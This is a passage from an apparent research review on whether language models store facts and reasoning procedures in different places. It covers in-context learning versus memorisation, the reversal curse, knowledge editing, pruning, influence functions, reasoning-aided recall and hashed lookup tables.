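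In these experiments, every character was equally common. In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the item at rank x is proportional to 1/x^α, and α is close to 1 for natural languages. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the most common character makes up about 10% of the images, and the character at rank 10,000 makes up about one image in 100,000.

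When α was 0, meaning no skew, the network learned to use the context and memorised nothing. At α = 1 it did well on both tests, because it had memorised the ten most common characters and could still label new ones from the context. Stronger skew destroyed in-context learning; at α = 3, three characters made up 97% of the data. The network never memorised the rare characters at any value of α.

All the labels were equally arbitrary and permanent, and only their frequency differed. If training generally kept arbitrary facts out of the weights, it would have kept the common labels out too. The result therefore fits the mixture view, in which common facts go into the weights. However, the context is an imperfect stand-in for a memory, because the training sequences supplied the rare labels each time and the network never had to store them anywhere.

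The weights did come to encode a general procedure, finding a matching image and copying its label, which worked almost as well on new characters as on familiar ones. Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never scored above chance on the in-context test. The bandit agents described earlier were recurrent too, but their levers changed in every episode, so memorising them was useless. Here the labels were fixed, so the networks could memorise them in their weights instead of reading them from the context.

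### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences, so that the context always contained the answer. The network's in-context ability rose and then disappeared, while the network slowly memorised the labels. The training error fell the whole time, so a developer who watched only the error would not have noticed that the in-context ability had disappeared.

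Deeper networks also lost in-context learning. Using more characters slowed the decline, and moderate skew (α = 1) delayed it, but at α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. The decline also occurred when the researchers replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models. Ordinary language has a large vocabulary and a skew close to α = 1, which Singh and colleagues suggest may be why nobody had reported such a decline in large language models.

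They also tentatively explain why memorising wins in the end. Attention gives each item in the context a weight proportional to e^s, where s is its matching score, so even items that don't match get some weight. Suppose one matching image scores 5 points higher than seven others. It gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 7), or about 95%, of the weight, and the other 5% goes to images that may have the wrong label. An association stored in the network's weights avoids this problem, so over a long training run it can reach a lower error.

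Adding a penalty on large weights to the training error preserved in-context learning most reliably. The ability then lasted as long as the researchers kept training, but the network memorised few labels or none. The penalty also helped when they applied it only to the feed-forward layers, which other research links to stored knowledge, but not when they applied it only to attention. This suggests that in-context learning and memorisation compete for capacity in the network. The researchers had to stop training at the right moment to get a network that did both.

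### Competition and cooperation between the strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked more closely at what replaces in-context learning. They gave a two-layer transformer two labelled images and then an unlabelled one, and applied the replacement test from the first section to the context. Suppose character X always has the label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. The tester swaps the labels in the context, so that X appears with 25, and then shows X again. A network that uses the pairing in the context will answer 25, while one that uses the pairing in its weights will answer 24.

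Early in training the network mostly answered 25, and by the end it answered 24. But when 24 was missing from the context, the network did barely better than chance. It had learned to use the pairing in its weights to pick out the right label in the context and copy it, rather than simply memorising the labels. A single answer therefore needed both the weights and the context.

In both the old and new strategies, attention in the second layer found a label and copied it. Only the first layer changed. At first it attached information about each image to the label that followed, so the second layer could find the label next to a matching image. Later it stopped doing this, and the second layer found the label through the memorised pairing. When the researchers took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of the run, the networks'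 behaviour hardly changed, except at the very beginning of training.

This sharing explains why in-context learning appears even though the network later stops using it. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only the context could help, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the fully trained second layer from the original run. In that run, the slower strategy had helped the faster one emerge by building the second layer. But a network that had fully learned the slower strategy never went on to develop in-context learning.

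Singh and colleagues describe the interaction with a small mathematical model. In simplified form, the error is

E = (E_c + μ) × E_w + κC

where E_c is the error of the context strategy, E_w the error of the strategy that uses memorised pairings, and C the cost of keeping both, with κ setting how much that cost counts. The context strategy is faster to learn, so E_c falls first. If μ is greater than 0, however, the product is still μ × E_w when E_c reaches 0, and only a fall in E_w can remove what is left. Training then favours the memorised pairings, and the cost C pushes the context strategy out. If μ is 0, there is nothing to gain by switching.

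In the character task, this handicap arose partly because the matching image in the context was a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one, even though the labels were no harder to memorise.

In other recent experiments, the outcome also depended on the data. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses small transformers that learn pairs of tokens. Training changed the weights mainly along four directions. Three served in-context learning and competed with the fourth, which held memorised pairs. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examines fine-tuning with worked examples in the context. The model's ability to use these examples steadily declined when they were chosen at random. When they were similar to the target, the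 model stored less in its weights but was also more inclined to copy wrong labels from the context.

These results mean that a test at one point in training is weak evidence about whether facts go to one store and reasoning to the other. A network can pass the replacement test after a million steps and fail it later, even though the data is the same and its error is lower.

### A division built in by design

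Unlike these networks, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine has a separate memory to write to. Whittington and colleagues published it in 2020 as a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. It moves through a series of small worlds and predicts which object it will encounter next. The worlds share a layout, such as a square grid, but the objects are in different places in each. On a grid, taking one step north, then east, south and west always leads back to the start, so a system that has learned this can predict the object there even if it has never made the last step before.

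Slow weights learn the layout, by computing a code for the next location from the current location and the chosen move. A fast memory binds each location to the object found there. In simplified form, the memory changes by

M ← λM + ηppᵀ

where M is the table of connection strengths, p a pattern of activity that combines location and object, η the strength of the new trace, and λ a number slightly below 1 that makes old traces fade. One visit is enough to store an object.

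Whittington and colleagues designed most of this split. They gave the machine separate codes for locations and objects, built the fast memory and chose its writing rule. They also moved the objects between worlds, so storing an object's place in the slow weights would not have lowered the error. The machine learned the location code and the rule for updating it during training, and some of its units came to fire in regular grids, like cells in the entorhinal cortex. This shows that slow weights can learn reusable structure while a fast memory holds the particulars, but not that a network would develop this division if its design allowed others.

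### Facts that work in one direction

A model may hold a fact in either store but reason with it better from one than from the other. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023. They fine-tuned language models on descriptions of invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The models could produce the description when given the name, but not the name when given the description.

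Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether the weights were responsible. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same descriptions or put the whole set in its context. The model then had to choose the right name from four. With the descriptions in context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. This happened because it chose names that had correctly completed other training sentences, so the low score partly reflects a misleading habit as well as the missing inference.

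The contrast was smaller with a richer set of facts. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense ("gruds are a type of abmes") and described them in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuned models now did better than chance on reversed statements. The researchers think other facts in the articles helped, since knowing that eagles have wings makes it easier to guess that they are birds. Putting the articles in the model's context still worked better on average, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the articles. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some logical inferences with the articles in its context than after fine-tuning.

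Since then, the reversal curse has looked more like a problem with isolated facts that a model has learned in one direction than like a fixed limit on weights. It remains a problem for facts such as who a company's new director is, because the director's name may appear in only a few similar sentences.

Procedures gave a different result in a preliminary experiment by the same group. The researchers invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, such as turning b^x into x^b, and taught the model some combinations of them. With few examples, putting them in the context worked better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew, and the fine-tuned model did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. This fits the idea that weights suit general procedures better than particular facts. However, the researchers scored the two kinds of test differently,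 so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Retrieving a past experience

Rats that explore a maze when they aren't hungry ignore the food in it, but go straight to it if they return hungry. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats learned something they had no use for at the time. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that neural networks are poor at this, and that the reversal curse is one example. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to predict "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but that training step doesn't make it more likely to answer "Plato" when asked who taught Aristotle.

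One experiment trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 invented facts. The training data also included the reversed form of 19,800 of these facts, as examples of how to reverse a statement, but left out the other 200 reversals. The networks could recall the original facts, and they could reverse a fact that was in the context. But they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. They could not combine the fact with the skill of reversing it, although both were in the weights.

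The researchers then added a retrieval system that placed the relevant training sentence in the context, along with some irrelevant ones. With this system, the networks answered most of the missing reversals correctly. Irrelevant sentences alone helped little, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more text. A second experiment, with made-up codes, produced the same pattern. Networks could recite the full definition of a code but failed to use entries that had never come up in an encoding exercise, unless retrieval placed the definition in the context.

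This reason for a separate store doesn't depend on interference or on the timing of weight updates. A network can apply any skill in its weights to a fact in the context, but it may be able to use a fact stored in the weights only for the task that taught it. However, the networks had to learn how to use the retrieved text. Without training documents that contained a fact together with its reversal, they scored only about 12% on missing reversals even with retrieval, and about 6% on the equivalent test for the codes. So a good external store didn't make up for weights that hadn't learned to use the context, and Chan and colleagues had found that this learning depends on the data.

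The retrieval system was also an "oracle", meaning the researchers made sure it found a relevant sentence. A real search program would have to work out from the question which sentences are relevant, the same difficulty the doctor faced with malaria. In a harder task, an agent had to find its way through a maze to objects that it had passed before but had never had as goals. Retrieval helped, but the agent still failed often, perhaps because it had to turn a memory into a long series of moves.

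Models do sometimes combine facts from their weights. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a study that trained a model on separate documents stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model sometimes answered in German. The researchers suggest that a chain of associations could produce this without logical inference, and they note that success rates in such studies are usually low. In their own data, networks without retrieval also did fairly well when similar entities tended to have similar properties.

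### Words that go together and facts a model can use

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why a fact in the weights can be so hard to use. A model can learn that "Copperton" often follows "the capital city of Andoria" without learning that Copperton is the capital. To test for this, they compared how likely the model was to produce "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After the model was fine-tuned on plain statements of such facts, the two probabilities were almost the same, even though it had seen each fact in ten wordings.

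They also wrote a second set of training texts that never stated the facts directly. One might list several cities with a colour for each, such as green for Copperton, and then mention that the capital of Andoria is green. Other cities appear just as often beside the country's name, so the model can't identify the capital by counting which words appear together. It has to connect the country to the city through the colour. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 20 pairs of invented facts about capitals and the animals they are famous for.

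| Type of question | LLaMA 3 8B, plain statements | LLaMA 3 8B, indirect texts | Gemma 7B, plain statements | Gemma 7B, indirect texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Needs other knowledge: which city's animal runs faster? | 65 | 84 | 55 | 68 |
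| Needs two facts: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The two kinds of training looked equally good on direct questions, which most closed-book tests use. After training on plain statements, a larger model with 70 billion parameters did no better on the questions that needed two facts, answering 35% correctly.

The two forms of knowledge also seemed to be in different parts of the weights. When the researchers undid the effects of fine-tuning in the middle layers, models trained on plain statements lost the ability to answer directly but kept their performance on multiple choice, which depended on the lowest third of the layers. A model may thus hold one form of a fact that supports recall and another that supports reasoning, both within its ordinary weights.

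### Making facts in the weights easier to use

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning could match learning from context, and sometimes beat it, if a model first added to the training data. They asked Gemini to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole data set as context and asked for conclusions that followed from each document. Then they fine-tuned the model on the originals and the additions together. This moves work from answering to training, and it requires guessing which inferences people will need later.

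Rewording a fact is not enough by itself, as Zhang and colleagues found with ten versions of each fact. The added text also needs to use the fact, for example by reversing it or stating its consequences. A well-known fact like the capital of France probably already appears in these forms, because people have written about Paris in so many ways. This may be another reason why networks handle common facts in their weights better than rare ones.

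How much the weights store from a text also depends on how useful similar text has been. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had given famous people random strings of letters as aliases and fine-tuned a language model on sentences that said whom each alias referred to. Each sentence carried one of two meaningless tags, and only one tag marked identities that agreed with the answers to questions elsewhere in the training data. The researchers then introduced new aliases under both tags, without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new people better if their aliases had come with the reliable tag. It had learned which tag marked useful sentences, and later training steps stored more from them.

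Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that when documents contained several versions of the same fact, fine-tuning worked better if each sentence was a separate training example. They suspect that a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text has already made predictable. The arithmetic of training supports this, because the correction to the right word's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. If a director's name appeared a few lines earlier and p is 0.99, the correction is 0.01. Without the earlier mention, p might be 0.1 and the correction 0.9. Training therefore does little to store a fact in the weights if the context reliably supplies it and the model can already use the context.

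### How far the experiments apply to large models

In their standard versions, the networks that label characters have 2 or 12 layers and represent each item with only 64 numbers. They can either look up a label or remember it, and the only general skill they need is finding a match and copying what comes with it. It is unknown whether a large model's ability to prove a theorem or plan a journey would compete with its stored facts in the same way. The fine-tuning experiments use much larger models, but Lampinen and colleagues tested only two sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash and left newer reasoning models to later work. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can bring a fact from its weights into its context and then reverse it there. But if someone asks who taught Aristotle, the model still has to come up with Plato's name before it can recall that Plato taught him.

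A model cannot have learned invented facts before the experiment, but using them may distort the results. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did much worse when the descriptions were in its context. The advantage of context may therefore be larger for realistic names than their nonsense data suggest.

Fine-tuning is also a poor substitute for the main training run. Lampinen and colleagues generally fine-tuned for 200 to 1,000 steps on a narrow set of documents. In the main run, a common fact appears in many sentences, mixed with text on every other subject. Their results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a developer adds a new director's name to a finished model than to how that model learned the capital of France.

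## Measurements inside ordinary trained models

Most language models have no separate memory module. When the context doesn't contain the answer, such a model has to get both the capital of France and the rules of logic from the same stack of layers. Different weights within that stack could still serve the two, so researchers can examine a finished model for a division that may have arisen in training without anyone designing it.

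### Feed-forward layers as memories

The best-known candidate for a fact store is the feed-forward layer. It consists of two matrices with a simple step f between them, which in many models turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of the first matrix can serve as a key, k_i, and the matching column of the second as a value, v_i. The layer then computes

FF(x) = Σ f(x · k_i) v_i

where x is the vector for the current token. Suppose x has a dot product of 3 with the first key, −1 with the second and 0.5 with the third. The output is 3v_1 + 0.5v_3, and the second value plays no part. A layer typically has four times as many keys as x has numbers, so a vector of 4,000 numbers meets about 16,000 keys in every layer.

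*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva and colleagues, pointed out that feed-forward layers use almost the same formula as earlier networks with an explicit memory, except that the earlier networks also rescaled the matches to add up to 1. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the words likely to come next. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), they investigated what the keys respond to by comparing the keys with the activity that training examples produced in the trained model. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) reports that the keys did detect specific patterns and that the values corresponded to distributions over the vocabulary.

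This description is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but it doesn't establish that the layers hold facts in particular. The same formula could describe a fact, where a key responds to "the capital of France is" and its value favours "Paris", or a general rule, where a key responds to an open bracket and its value favours a closing one. Han and colleagues, whose ablations the first section described, found the neurons that mattered for physical and social reasoning in these layers.

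### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. The researcher gives the model "The capital of France is" and records its internal vectors, then runs the sentence again with random noise added to the vectors for "France", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". In further noisy runs, the researcher restores one recorded vector at a time. If restoring a vector brings "Paris" back, that vector carried information needed for the answer. The feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues took this as the place where the model looks up the fact, and designed the editing method ROME to change a layer there. ROME's edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location.

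*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, challenged that inference. They compared tracing results with editing success and found that tracing gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit. A successful edit at the location suggested by tracing doesn't show that the edit had to be made there or would have worked less well elsewhere, or that edits work better where the tracing result is stronger.

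The likely reason is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where information passes through the unaltered model. But each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in an earlier or later layer can add enough of the new answer to outweigh the old one. These models therefore pass the editing test only in the narrow sense that changing one layer can change the answer.

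Researchers still associate feed-forward layers with factual recall, but the idea that each fact is stored in one place has held up poorly. Merullo and colleagues also found memorised text hard to locate and think it is probably spread widely. In some early and late layers, though, they could more easily distinguish the weights involved in reciting it.

### Layers built to store facts

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford built a fact-storing feed-forward layer directly. One part of the layer turns each key into a short code, and the other turns the code into the right value. They also trained small one-layer transformers to use such layers, and the transformers recalled more than 99% of the facts.

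They then replaced the whole feed-forward layer with another that held different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its error on other tokens changed by less than 3%. When they changed 10% of the facts, swapping the layer scored twice as well as ROME and two other editing methods. The layers they swapped in had learned their facts by ordinary gradient training, so a trained layer can work as a replaceable store.

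This is a clear pass on the replacement test, but Dugan and colleagues had to alter the transformer to get it. They removed the connection that normally lets a vector bypass the feed-forward layer, and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention could not store facts too. They made these changes, which ordinary models don't have, because the transformer might otherwise have memorised the facts itself.

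A simpler recipe followed in 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, fill a layer with facts in one calculation, without any training. They draw two random matrices, A and G, and turn each key into a longer vector by multiplying the entries of Ak by the matching entries of Gk. If φ(k) is that longer vector and F the number of facts, then reading the layer with a query q returns

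(1/F) Σ v_i (φ(k_i) · φ(q))

This is the memory from the section on theory, in which every overlapping fact adds some of its own value to the answer, except that the overlaps are smaller. On average, and apart from a constant factor, φ(k_i) · φ(q) is the square of k_i · q, so an overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The correct fact has an overlap of 1, which stays 1. The layer still finds the right value when attention supplies a slightly inaccurate key, as long as the inaccuracy stays below a limit that shrinks as the number of facts grows.

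The recipe proves that a feed-forward layer can store facts efficiently without learning anything else, but not that training produces such layers. Garcia and colleagues leave open how pretrained language models store their facts.

### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo and colleagues studied weights produced by ordinary training. The first section used their main results as an example of ablation, but their method also helps explain what kind of division they found.

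Curvature measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance δ in some direction raises the error by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature in that direction. A move of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the error if h is 10, but only 0.0005 if h is 0.1.

Earlier research had linked memorised examples with high curvature, because a small change to the weights ruins a model's recitation of a passage. Merullo and colleagues realised that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose one direction in the weights serves a rule of grammar and has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages. Another direction serves a single memorised passage and has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the grammar direction but only 0.1 for the memorisation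 direction. Weights that many passages share therefore rank highest by average curvature.

To estimate the average, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the vectors going into each feed-forward matrix and the error signals coming back. They found the main directions in each set and paired every input direction with every error direction. Each pair defines one component of the matrix, and the product of the two directions' strengths estimates that component's curvature. In layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model, they edited two matrices per layer, keeping the highest-curvature components that together accounted for 60% of the curvature and removing the rest.

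Editing reduced the model's success rate at reciting a set of passages from its training data from 99.9% to 3.4%, and at reciting famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. The method needed no list of texts to remove, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The edited model still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The table shows its percentage accuracy on some other tasks.

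| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whether a logical expression is true | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Putting three objects in order from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Trivia with the source supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Closed-book trivia | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4 | 39.6 |
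| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 |

Logic survived the cut, but arithmetic suffered more than trivia did, which suggests that the cut did not separate facts from reasoning. Rare facts generally suffered more than common ones, although the researchers had only a rough ranking of frequency. The cut seems to have separated weights that many inputs use from weights that few inputs use. Logic and common facts depend mostly on the widely used weights, while rare facts, arithmetic and recited passages depend more on the others. This is close to what the mixture view predicts for removing a memory.

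Recitation of memorised passages is a poor proxy for factual knowledge. The researchers compared their cut with an existing method that uses a list of memorised texts to learn which weights to remove. That method reduced recitation of similar passages to 6% but lowered closed-book trivia scores only from 78.0% to 76.6%. It also left 60% of the historical quotations intact, so it had not removed memorised text in general.

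The curvature experiment shows only a single dissociation, and it somewhat reduced the model's general ability to predict text. It also can't show that the information is gone, and the researchers expect that memorised text could resurface after further training. They didn't teach the model new facts, so the experiment didn't test for interference.

### Pruning and the use of context

Pruning, a blunter way to damage a model, sets a chosen share of its weights to zero, usually to save computing. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Their main method adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. They measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its starting value.

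| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 50–60% |
| Questions with a source that contradicts the real answer | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples in the context | 60–70% |

For the last task, the context contained 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label that followed a hidden rule. The model had to label a new set of numbers, so facts about the world didn't help. Making the rule harder to learn didn't change the outcome, which counts against the idea that the model kept its performance only because the task was easy.

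Some questions came with a source that contradicted what the model had learned, which makes them a replacement test for the context. The pruned models still gave the source's answer, and one gave it 9.7% more often than before pruning. Pruning may have weakened the competing answer in that model's weights, but Jin and colleagues don't establish this.

They also compared separately trained models of different sizes that had learned from the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion came within 5% of the largest when the source was in the context. Their explanation is that storing more independent facts takes proportionally more parameters, which fits the capacity limits described earlier, while one small mechanism for using the context can serve every task.

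But these results don't show that the two abilities use different weights. Pruning affects the whole network, and recall may fail sooner under any damage. For more direct evidence, Jin and colleagues pruned the attention and feed-forward layers of one 13-billion-parameter model separately. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on closed-book questions by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights did. Pruning either kind of layer had about the same effect on learning a rule from examples. This is also a single dissociation, and it is complicated by the difference in layer size. A transformer with the usual proportions has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so pruning 60% of each removes more from the feed-forward layers.

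The tasks also leave out most of what people mean by reasoning. Copying an answer from a supplied page and sorting numbers by a hidden rule both require using the context, but neither involves a long argument.

### The documents behind an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the training data instead of damaging the model. They wanted to know which documents had made a given answer more likely. Retraining the model without each document in turn would show this, but it would cost far too much. They therefore estimated each document's influence from the formula

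I = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where ∇L(x, θ) is the slope of the error on document x, ∇f(θ) is the slope of the logarithm of the answer's probability, and H describes the curvature of the training error. A document scores highly if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. Dividing by the curvature takes account of how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place.

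The researchers scored 5 million documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as when a particular library opened, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points.

They then looked for the answers among the 500 most influential documents for each question. With the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Other documents among the 5 million contained answers to some of the mathematical steps, but those documents had little influence. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in formulas or computer code, were among the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all of the larger model's.

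A document that influenced the models' answers to one slope question also tended to influence their answers to others with different numbers, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, the shared influence mostly disappeared. So these models had learned a method from many worked examples, and used it for problems whose answers they had not simply looked up.

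The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so Ruis and colleagues can't rule out that the models relied on a few very influential documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. Unexpectedly, the larger model's reasoning depended slightly more on its top-ranked documents than its factual answers did. The researchers suggest that a fact may need to appear in many documents before a model can memorise it.

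The study applies none of the four tests for separate storage. It shows that facts and procedures come from different documents, which is compatible with storing both in the same place. The researchers calculated influence only through the feed-forward weights and treated attention as fixed, so the influence they calculated for the documents about slopes ran through the same kind of layer that other researchers treat as a store of facts.

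### Reasoning as an aid to recall

The studies so far compare recall and reasoning as two separate abilities. But many recent models write out intermediate text before they answer, which helps them recall facts as well as solve problems.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the original text up to the point where the answer appears. If a model could supply the answer without thinking first, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

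By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they did not know 25–33%. When allowed to think before answering, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they otherwise could not. The definitions make some of the gap between storage and knowledge inevitable, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. They don't explain why thinking closes so much of the gap.

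Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found no evidence that thinking helps by breaking complicated questions into parts. In three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, complicated questions benefited no more from reasoning than simple ones. They then investigated what else the reasoning text was doing, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One experiment replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model was apparently using the extra computation steps. But on the first set, accuracy improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

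Real reasoning helped more than meaningless filler text, and related facts account for much of the difference. The model gave a wrong name when it was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and answered immediately. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the name right. The researchers extracted the facts from this list, removed the one that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with its reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When it was given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

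The related facts can also mislead, because the model has to recall them too. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the facts and the answers. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, the difference was much smaller but didn't disappear.

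Developers can train models to use reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding a 20-billion-parameter model for correct answers to trivia questions. The model's exact-match score on trivia rose by 27.1%, but its recall score rose by only 9.9%, so some of the improvement may have been in how it worded its answers. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, the two scores rose by 1.5% and 0.6%.

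*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write down facts that might connect a question to its answer, and rewards it when a separate model with fixed weights answers correctly using them. For one 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 24.4% to 31.3% on three sets of questions that each require several facts. According to an automated check, over 80% of the added facts could not have come from the supplied context, and more than half were facts the model could not produce when asked directly.

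These findings make the ablation studies harder to interpret. A closed-book question tests both whether a fact is in a model's weights and whether the model can retrieve it. When Merullo and colleagues or Jin and colleagues removed weights and closed-book scores fell, some facts may have remained in the model even though it could no longer retrieve them. Damaging a model's reasoning could also lower its factual scores without removing any stored facts. Either effect could make recall and reasoning look more or less separate than their storage is.

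### Fast and slow answers

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2026) separate knowledge from reasoning by changing the prompt. They ask a model for a quick answer, which they attribute to knowledge, and then for a slow one, and they attribute the difference between the two answers to reasoning. The slow prompt, given in the paper's 2025 version, is an instruction to explore, check and revise thoughts before giving a solution.

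Across 15 models, thinking before answering improved results in mathematics, physics and chemistry but sometimes worsened them in subjects that depend more on knowledge. Larger models did better on the measures of both knowledge and reasoning, with the greater gain in knowledge. These results help in deciding when to let a model think, but the method can mislabel what the model is doing. It would count a quick answer to 17 + 25 as knowledge, even though the model may calculate it inside its layers. It would also count the improvement from a slow answer about the kings of Nepal as reasoning, even though the model improves by recalling more. The method measures how extra text affects a model's answers, so it doesn't establish where the model stores anything.

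Yang and colleagues also conclude that knowledge is mainly in a model's lower layers and reasoning in its higher ones. A simple version of this is hard to reconcile with Merullo and colleagues' finding that cutting weights from the upper third of the network damaged factual recall but left most logic intact. The two studies used different methods and models, so there may still be some tendency of this kind.

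*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) assumes that ordinary training leaves knowledge and reasoning entangled. As a remedy, it trains a model briefly on abstract, structured data before normal text, so that the model can learn general procedures without relying on the meanings of words. In the experiments, this improved later training on language, code and mathematics. The improvement shows that a model can learn some useful procedures before most facts, but the model still goes on to learn both in the same weights.

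## Models with a trained lookup table

Some newer language models, unlike those in the previous section, have a large table of trained entries beside their stack of layers and use it from the start of training. Such a model could store a company director's name in the table, in the main weights, or partly in each.

### From learned keys to hashed phrases

Memory layers, which Lin and colleagues used to add trivia facts with less forgetting, are the forerunners of these tables. In a memory layer, the network reads the few slots whose trained keys best match a query computed from its current vector. Checking a million keys for every token would be slow, so in 2019 Lample and colleagues built the keys from two halves. The network compares half of its query with 1,000 first halves and the other half with 1,000 second halves. The halves combine into a million keys, but the search takes only about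 2,000 comparisons. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) cites work by Berges and colleagues in which models with memory layers outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation.

The address in a memory layer depends on the network's internal state, so the system can't determine which slots to read until it has processed the text up to that layer. Engram, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026, computes its addresses from the words themselves. Cheng and colleagues designed it because much of ordinary text consists of names and set phrases, which a standard network has to reconstruct every time they occur.

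### Looking up "Alexander the Great"

Suppose a text contains the name "Alexander the Great", and each word is one token. When the model reaches "Great", Engram replaces each token with a standard form, so that "Great" and "great" count as the same token. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. Engram then takes the short sequences that end at the current token, "the great" and "alexander the great".

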